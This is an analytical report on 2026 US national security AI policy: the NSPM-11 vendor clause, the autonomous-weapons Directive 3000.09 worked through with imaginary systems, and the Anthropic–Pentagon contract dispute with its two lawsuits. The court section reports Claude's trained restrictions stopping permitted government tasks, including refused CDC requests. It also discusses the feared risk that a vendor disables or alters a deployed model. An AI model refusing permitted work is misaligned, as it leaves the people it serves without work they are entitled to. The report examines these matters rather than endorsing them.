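NSPM-11's best-known clause is against vendors disabling or altering AI systems that American forces depend on. It followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's model.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether government approval would excuse only a modification or also a shutdown. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies the exception to both. If Larch's developer discovered that the model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, the fact sheet's reading would let the developer ask the army for permission to suspend Larch while it worked on a repair. Under the stricter reading, the developer should not have the ability to suspend Larch at all.

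The developer's control also depends on where the model runs. If Larch runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off whatever the contract says, and the army can only seek a remedy afterwards. If the army has a copy on its own computers, the developer can't access that copy without the army's permission, even to send an urgent security fix.

The order to terminate contracts covers much more than shutdowns. It applies to any repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with any of the policies in the four pillars, so a company that embedded ideological bias in its models could be covered. The order also extends to contracts in which the offending company is only a subcontractor, so a defence contractor could lose its contract because of the conduct of Larch's developer.

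Trump does not say how many incidents make a pattern, or whether a company can respond before the agency decides. It is also unclear whether a company breaks the policy if it openly negotiates a limit on use before signing. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the clause targets companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The White House probably intended this, but the four pillars do not explicitly mention negotiated limits.

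Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include urgent operations, testing, and sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, and can't delegate this to a deputy.

Biden's 2024 waivers also lasted up to a year, but they let an agency use an AI system without one of the normal precautions, whereas a 2026 waiver lets an agency keep working with a company it would otherwise have to drop. If the army skipped Larch's realistic testing today, NSPM-11 itself would not require it to count or report that decision.

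### The ordered documents and what has appeared

Trump gave officials until 3 September 2026 for the 90-day tasks and until 3 October for the 120-day ones.

| Task | Due in 2026 | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| Classified annex | 3 September | Not stated |
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | Pentagon |
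| Plan for computing facilities, including an AI test range | 3 September | President's science adviser and the budget office |
| Faster procurement | 3 October | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| Partnerships to protect companies' models from theft and copying | 3 October | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence and NSA |
| Risk strategy and baseline security practices | 3 October | Director of National Intelligence, Pentagon and NSA |
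| Standard test methods | 3 October | Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, through the NSA's director |
| Training curriculum | 3 October | Director of National Intelligence and Pentagon |
| Reserve of outside AI experts | 3 October | Federal personnel office |

The policy for national security systems matters most of these for ordinary use, because it is the most likely replacement for Biden's framework. Trump cancelled the old framework immediately but gave officials three months to write the new policy. In the meantime, agencies still had to follow existing law and their own departments' rules, but they had no common list of high-impact uses.

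He ordered that the policy stay as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies and include reporting requirements. Biden's officials had also worked from the civilian rules of their time, so the new policy could bring back some of the old precautions.

The Commerce Department has no seat on the committee helping to write the policy. Trump re-established the committee in *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, which he signed a week after NSPM-11. Its four members are the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal government, and a deputy to the NSA's director. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it.

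As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the policy, the risk strategy or the test methods, or to have confirmed that the classified annex exists. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, and the public should not expect to read this one. The risk strategy and test methods must go to White House advisers before publication, and Trump wants the methods published only "where appropriate". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the documents are late, under review or already in use.

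Congress has started a parallel effort that a president can't cancel by memorandum. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the defence act for 2026 provides for a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses, and guidelines for buying future ones. If the Pentagon follows both sets of instructions, its testers could have one method from Congress and another from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, which officials would have to reconcile.

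### Side by side

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests commercial models for dangers to the public | The institute led unclassified tests; the NSA took classified cyber tests and the Energy Department nuclear ones | No agency named |
| Who tests systems for military use | The agency considering the use | National security agencies, with standard methods from the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence |
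| What is forbidden | Nine uses, including untested casualty estimates and removing humans from nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Who reports to whom | The institute and several departments to the president; agencies to the national security adviser on high-impact uses and skipped precautions | Agencies to White House advisers on test methods, risk strategy and exceptions for vendors |
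| What is public | The framework, any categories agencies added to its lists, and the number of waivers | The memorandum; other documents at officials' discretion |

Biden addressed his memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce among many others. Trump's has 15 addressees, including the heads of the FBI and the federal personnel office, but not the Secretary of Commerce. Neither the institute's name nor that of its parent agency, NIST, appears in Trump's text.

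In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body and that Trump "brings testing in-house". This is only partly right, because Biden had already left the testing of military systems to the agencies that would use them. For those systems, Trump asked for one set of methods for all agencies. That could be an improvement if the methods are good, since an agency that designs its own test can be tempted to design one that its favourite product will pass.

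The larger change was that the institute lost its presidential mandate to test models for public dangers, its annual report to the president, and its right to other agencies' results within 30 days. Its work continued because it has its own agreements with developers and its own instructions from the Commerce Secretary. In October 2026 the institute and the NSA's AI centre, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, joined other bodies in advising organisations on how to prepare for AI incidents, according to NSA (2026), so the two can evidently still work together. But the NSA could now find a dangerous ability in Larch and keep the result to itself without breaking an instruction from the president.

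### The case for the new memorandum

The White House said in its fact sheet that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and had left American forces dangerously dependent on single vendors. The first complaint has some basis. Under Biden's framework, chief AI officers were to promote "equity and inclusion" in how their agencies governed AI, and agencies were to check whether models performed worse for some demographic groups. But that check can also be a matter of accuracy, because a system that often misidentifies people from one ethnic group will send soldiers after the wrong people.

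The complaint about single vendors is harder to support. In NSM-25, Biden told officials to keep the market competitive and to make it easier for companies without experienced contracting teams to sell to the government. The Pentagon may still have relied too heavily on one supplier, but the memorandum did not require it to do so. By May 2026, a month before Trump replaced the memorandum, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

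Trump's complaint in NSPM-11 about "undue bureaucracy" is more persuasive. Twelve practices, an annual inventory, a governance board and several kinds of report create a lot of work, and a small agency might delay a harmless tool because nobody had time to complete the paperwork. It is unclear whether the precautions delayed any useful systems, and the White House fact sheet gave no examples.

Support also came from outside the government. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, called the memorandum "an important step", Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Carson approved of its attention to technical talent, secure computing, testing facilities and updated rules for autonomous weapons. His group had earlier criticised the Pentagon for overlooking the need to hire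 AI experts, and Trump ordered agencies to use special pay and hiring powers to attract them. However, agencies had yet to carry out most of what Carson praised, and the test range depends on funding from Congress.

### The criticisms

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump had replaced detailed protections with only general promises. EPIC pointed out that the old framework had listed banned uses and specific precautions, while NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. The deadline for a new policy has since passed and the White House has not published one, which weakens the reply it could have given in June that a new policy was coming.

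EPIC also noted that Trump's memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although many of the relevant protections also cover noncitizens living in the United States. The memorandum separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution, and a president can't reduce noncitizens' constitutional rights by not mentioning them. But an analyst who reads only the memorandum might think that a permanent resident's data needs less care than a citizen's.

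Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the second half of the Council on Foreign Relations article, was less troubled by the text. He found "more continuity than change" in it, because both presidents made human commanders responsible for what their forces do with AI. But he doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out the policy, since in his view it had spent eighteen months acting as if executive power had no limits.

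Horowitz is right about the principle, but the two presidents gave outsiders very different ways to check whether agencies followed it. Under Biden's framework, someone who distrusted the Pentagon could at least have asked for the public number of waivers or complained that it had ignored a specific ban. Under NSPM-11, outsiders have to rely more on trust, which makes Horowitz's worry about the people in charge more serious.

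Nguyen thought that Trump had treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Nguyen's main concern was who decides what the armed forces may lawfully do with a commercial model. The vendor clause settles who controls a system once it is in use, but not whether the developer, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress should set the limits on its use.

He wanted Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the main testing requirements into law, and to pay for independent evaluation. That would prevent the next president from revoking those rules without Congress, as Trump had revoked Biden's. Congress could do this in the defence act for 2027. LawAI reports that committee drafts already include provisions on autonomous weapons policy and the purchase of AI.

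## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets out how Pentagon officials must design, test and approve autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revision that Trump ordered in NSPM-11, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. Paul Scharre, who later annotated the policy in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), led the group that drafted it. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. The drafters considered causes ranging from coding errors to enemy hacking.

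Many people misread the policy as a restriction on developing these weapons. News reports described it as a ban, and according to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders treated its review process as a barrier to autonomous weapons. The directive's ten-year term ended in 2022, and officials used the revision to make the process clearer. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the revision was "not a major policy change". The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior approval, and a working group to advise on the reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed, so it called the new text an inadequate response to the dangers.

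### What counts as autonomous

The Pentagon classifies a weapon by its operator's role, however advanced the technology is. A weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which don't need that person's approval to engage a target.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A missile that homes in on its target after launch can therefore be semi-autonomous if its crew fires it in a way that makes it likely to find only the target they chose.

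The designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon doesn't define "appropriate". The right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation, according to a 2018 government paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A commander can exercise this judgment before launch, by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, and nobody has to approve each shot.

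In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) had explained that the requirement for human judgment does not mean a human is in the loop. The Research Service is right about the directive's text, because a weapon that waited for an operator to choose each target would not meet the definition of autonomous. The official may have been describing current practice, or may only have meant that some person is always responsible.

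The directive contains no list of forbidden weapons. It does not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, although it makes them harder to approve than some weapons that target equipment.

### A drone goes through the process

Suppose the US Army wants a drone, called Thistle, that searches a ten-kilometre square for up to 40 minutes for one model of mobile missile launcher and dives on any it finds. The Army expects the enemy to jam Thistle's radio link, so it will attack without an operator's approval. Thistle is autonomous because the operator chooses a type of target and an area, but not a particular launcher.

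The Army can do early research and build prototypes without senior approval, but it needs that approval before "formal development". This stage starts at a decision point called Milestone B in a major programme, and after the preliminary design review in smaller ones. By then the Army may have spent years on Thistle and be reluctant to give it up.

| Stage | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
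| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Waiver of either review | Deputy Secretary of Defense, if any of the four officials above asks for one |

The Vice Chairman is the second most senior officer in the armed forces, and the under secretaries are civilians. Before development begins, they check that Thistle's design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Thistle must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or signal for instructions. Jamming its radio would block that signal, so the Army would have to design it to stop in that case. The officials also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review, which Army lawyers prepare in coordination with the Pentagon's General Counsel.

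During development, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees tests of whether the drone works as designed. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic trials and approves the test plans for major programmes. Testers must assume that the enemy will adapt, perhaps by giving a lorry the outline of a launcher. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone.

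The directive requires "sufficient confidence" in the results but sets no numerical threshold. Suppose Thistle flies over 200 civilian lorries in trials and attacks none of them. If the trials are independent and resemble the battlefield, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by 200). At that rate, a fleet of Thistles that inspected 1,000 civilian lorries in a war would attack about 15. Officials must decide whether that is good enough or the Army must run more trials.

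Before the military fields a weapon, lawyers review whether it is consistent with American and international law, especially the law of war. They review the weapon and its intended use, not each future strike. Thistle might pass review for use in an empty desert, but a commander who released it over a crowded town would still be accountable for that decision.

The senior officials then check that testers have assessed the drone in realistic conditions, that operators understand its limits, and that someone will monitor changes in how and where the Army uses it. "Fielding" means operational use, so the Army could fly Thistle in an exercise without this approval but could not send a prototype to war.

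Approval covers only the version of the Thistle that officials reviewed. If the Army later trained it to attack radar trucks, it would need new approval before developing that version and again before fielding it. The same applies to "substantial" changes in the drone's algorithms, mission, surroundings or expected countermeasures. The directive does not define "substantial", which could be a recurring problem for a drone whose software changes every month.

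### Exemptions and the waiver

Some weapons don't need the senior reviews. Small changes to Thistle show where the exemptions begin and end.

| Version of Thistle | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Attacks only three launchers that an operator has picked out | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Defends a staffed base against a mass drone attack, with an operator able to stop it | No |
| Defends an uncrewed ship against enemy drones, with an operator able to stop it | No |
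| Jams enemy radars without physical force | No |
| Defends a staffed base against soldiers | Yes, because the exemptions for defence cover only equipment as targets |
| Defends a staffed base against drones, with no operator able to stop it | Yes |

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The Pentagon's buying rules are supposed to require programmes to record why they think an exemption applies. A commander who wanted to use a base's defensive drones to hunt launchers behind enemy lines would need specific approval first.

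If the Deputy Secretary waives the senior reviews for an "urgent military need", the separate rules on testing and legal review stay in force, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that anyone followed them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define "urgent".

### Why targeting software falls outside

Larch, the imaginary targeting model from earlier, does not carry or fire anything, so on the usual reading the directive does not cover it. The Army could therefore use it without the tests, legal reviews or signatures that Thistle needs, although other rules on buying and testing software would still apply.

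If officials did treat Larch as part of a weapon, it would probably be semi-autonomous. The definition includes systems that suggest targets to operators or rank targets the operators have selected, as long as a person makes the final choice. Larch would then need testing and a legal review but would still be exempt from the senior reviews, even if an officer approved every proposal within seconds.

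Now suppose the Army connects Larch directly to a fleet of drones that fly to whatever coordinates they receive, and nobody approves the targets. Together, Larch and the drones are an autonomous weapon system, because Larch picks the targets and does not count as an operator, which the directive defines as a person. The drones may look semi-autonomous because they don't pick their own targets. Reviewers could miss that the combined system is autonomous if the Army bought the software and the drones from different companies and submitted them separately.

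The directive also excludes cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered them and that the Pentagon had seen no need to add them.

### The missing revision

In mid-August 2026, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's list of its policies, *DoW Issuances*, still gave the directive's date as 25 January 2023. No newer text had surfaced by early December, and the department does not appear to have given a reason.

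The Pentagon could have finished the revision without releasing it, but that would be a change of practice, since officials published the 2023 text and briefed reporters on the day it took effect. By law, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, must also explain any change to the congressional defense committees within 30 days. If he met the deadline, they should have heard by early October.

The committees had little information about the revision before that. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth asking what it would contain, and about a week later he told NOTUS that he had not received a reply. Gallego feared that the Pentagon would remove people from decisions to kill. Horowitz was less worried, because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. His argument is a good reason to expect the testing rules to survive, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the senior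 reviews, which can also stop a reliable weapon because it creates legal or diplomatic trouble.

Hegseth's own priorities point towards faster approval. In a January strategy memo he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes that line as a sign of how the Pentagon is likely to weigh speed against security.

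### The argument over definitions

Some analysts want the revision to cover targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the drones. It proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon system include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human action, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software commanding one.

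That would cover Larch if it were wired directly to the drones, but not if an officer approved each target, because a person would still intervene. The think tank also argues, much more broadly, that the directive should apply to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Taken literally, this could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers. Senior officials could not review all such software, and if they tried, they would have less time for Thistle.

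Noah Tan took a more cautious position in Just Security in July 2026. He agreed that there is no consensus on what "autonomous weapons" means, but thought the Pentagon's definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. There is a strong case for this, because a definition based on what the operator does applies equally to a 1990s radar-hunting drone and one running a frontier model, and it will not go out of date when the technology changes.

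Changing the exemptions might be more useful. The Pentagon could keep its definitions and require senior review for any semi-autonomous system that proposes targets faster than its operators can check them. It would have to choose a threshold, such as the minimum time an officer needs per target, and then measure whether officers take that time. Neither change would necessarily slow the armed forces much. CSIS wants them to experiment with autonomy sooner, and warns that Russia is already learning from the autonomous systems it uses in Ukraine.

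### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, four weeks after the revision was due, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands run operations, while the Army, Navy and other services normally recruit, train and equip the forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants this command to have "service-like authorities" as well, and a four-star commander. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

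A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. In a memo of 30 November, the team's leaders promised to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the year and to send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the leaders wrote that without it the secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth might therefore set up much of the command before Congress approves it.

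The revised directive will need to cover the new command's duties. The 2023 text requires the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command to test weapons, arrange legal reviews and submit systems for approval. Other combatant commanders have duties only for how they use weapons. If the new command buys its own drones, the Pentagon should state that the command has the same duties as the Army would have for Thistle. Otherwise the command and the services could each assume that the other was responsible.

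It could also produce far more weapons to review. The Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the department requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, 240 times as much. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the same budget request proposed cutting the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. If Congress agreed to both, a much smaller office would have to oversee realistic trials of many more drones.

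### Who checks compliance

The service that wants a weapon first decides whether the weapon needs senior review. It can ask the working group for advice, but the directive does not require this. If the Army wrongly classified Thistle as semi-autonomous, the testing officials or the General Counsel's lawyers might notice, but none of them has an explicit duty to check every classification. The directive sets no penalties, so enforcement depends on ordinary discipline and on senior officials refusing to approve weapons submitted for review.

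There is some evidence that Pentagon staff do not always follow related rules. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog published a survey of AI projects, including weapons that recognise targets or see through camouflage. Officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The finding is relevant to the directive because autonomous weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's AI principles, but it does not show that anyone fielded a weapon without a required senior review.

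Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to give it more information about autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive. The act for 2025 added a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the act for 2026 added legal reviews to that report.

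The 2026 act also requires written notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* extends the duty to "any successor directive", so Hegseth can't avoid it by renumbering the policy. But if he removed the senior reviews altogether, there would be no waivers to report. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon also need not tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date.

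All these documents go to the defence committees, but the public has seen almost nothing about actual reviews. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review as of 2019. A Pentagon official would not tell campaigners in 2023 whether this had changed. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. As of March 2026, senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon has reviewed no weapons, approved several in secret or classified them all as exempt.

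Courts are unlikely to enforce the directive, and none appears to have done so. It is internal policy and gives civilians no way to complain. A judge could still apply the law of war or a statute to conduct the directive covers. The notification duties are law, but the defense secretary owes them to Congress, so a civilian would also struggle to get a court to enforce them.

### How easily a secretary can change it

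Deputy secretaries approved both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive. Hegseth or his deputy could replace it without a vote or public consultation, and would only have to tell Congress afterwards. Horowitz thinks Congress should write into law that people remain central to decisions about force.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a draft defence act for 2027 that would put the directive's review process into law, require a way for operators to intervene, and create a database of failures and near misses. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The House committee's looser draft would give the Pentagon a year to update the directive and require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Neither draft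 had become law by July.

The Senate's draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's text would require personnel to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons after deploying them (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). That could rule out Thistle, which the Army wants because it keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a commander who sets the area and the 40-minute limit in advance has met the monitoring requirement. The Senate draft also does not mention the Deputy Secretary's waiver, so it is unclear whether the Army could still use one to send Thistle to a war without the senior reviews.

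## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract limits

Pentagon officials decide how much autonomy a weapon may have, but a company that sells AI to the armed forces can also write limits into its contract. Anthropic did so from 2024, and for more than a year the Pentagon raised no objection. In February 2026 the company refused to drop its last two limits, and the government tried to bar it from all federal work. Anthropic has since won in one court and lost in another.

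### The 2025 contracts

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Anthropic signed its two-year agreement in July 2025, when its model Claude was already well established in government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the largely undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. A Pentagon security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects.

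Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. Military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and once a copy of the model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not alter it or switch it off. Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary targeting model, had sold it to the US Army on the same terms. The Army would keep to the contract as long as an officer chose each target. If the Army connected Larch directly to armed drones, it would break the contract, but the developer would find out only if somebody told it. The developer could then go to court, but the drones might already have been flying for months.

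### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving generative AI to millions of staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

The sides later disagreed about what Anthropic had asked for at a meeting on 4 December. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said the company's leaders told him officials would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to either limit. He described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two limits. Still, Michael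 had good reason to reject the arrangement he described, because a commander with minutes to act would not want to depend on a phone call to a company.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

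Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make the company provide Claude without its limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Claude was both too risky to use and too important to do without. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about its models being insecure.

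Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

### The measures against the company

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the armed forces could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped any military supplier, even a caterer, from using Claude.

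Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk only afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Claude reportedly stayed in use in the meantime, including in the Maven targeting system.

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

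### Two laws and two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had made separate designations under two different laws, as the company explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
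| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

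The wording of the two laws helps explain the different results. An American company openly disputing a contract does not look much like an adversary planning sabotage, but it is a "person". Both laws also require the secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that Congress meant section 3252 to cover covert acts, such as inserting hidden malicious code, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not comparable.

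She also found that the Pentagon had changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a deployed model, he instead cited the risk that it might tamper with a future version. Many other suppliers could do that too. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before using it, and Michael had not explained why those tests would miss such tampering.

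The Pentagon also broke its own procedures. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth said that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning military suppliers from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

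Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier through its normal procedures, a remedy Amodei himself had suggested.

### Why it lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic, however, estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns.

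The same three judges upheld the exclusion in September by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. He relied partly on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in an overseas operation had also left officials unsure whether the model would work when they needed it.

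Katsas's argument does not depend on Anthropic having a remote off switch, because a refusal learned in training comes with every copy of the model. But the incidents are weak evidence about Claude Gov. Lin found that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In a conversation with a military software vendor, an Anthropic executive had apparently questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company did not object, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation.

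A buyer who can't inspect how a model was trained can never be sure when it will refuse, and Katsas was right to take that uncertainty seriously. But the government had conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If this uncertainty is enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon could exclude any frontier developer it had a dispute with.

Katsas and Lin also drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's reasoning. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Officials acted only after Anthropic rejected a term they considered essential, so Katsas attributed their action to the rejection rather than the campaigning. Lin pointed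 out that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without mentioning a security risk, and had raised one only once the argument became public.

Both judges may be partly right. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop the caterer from using it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech question.

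### Where the case stands in December 2026

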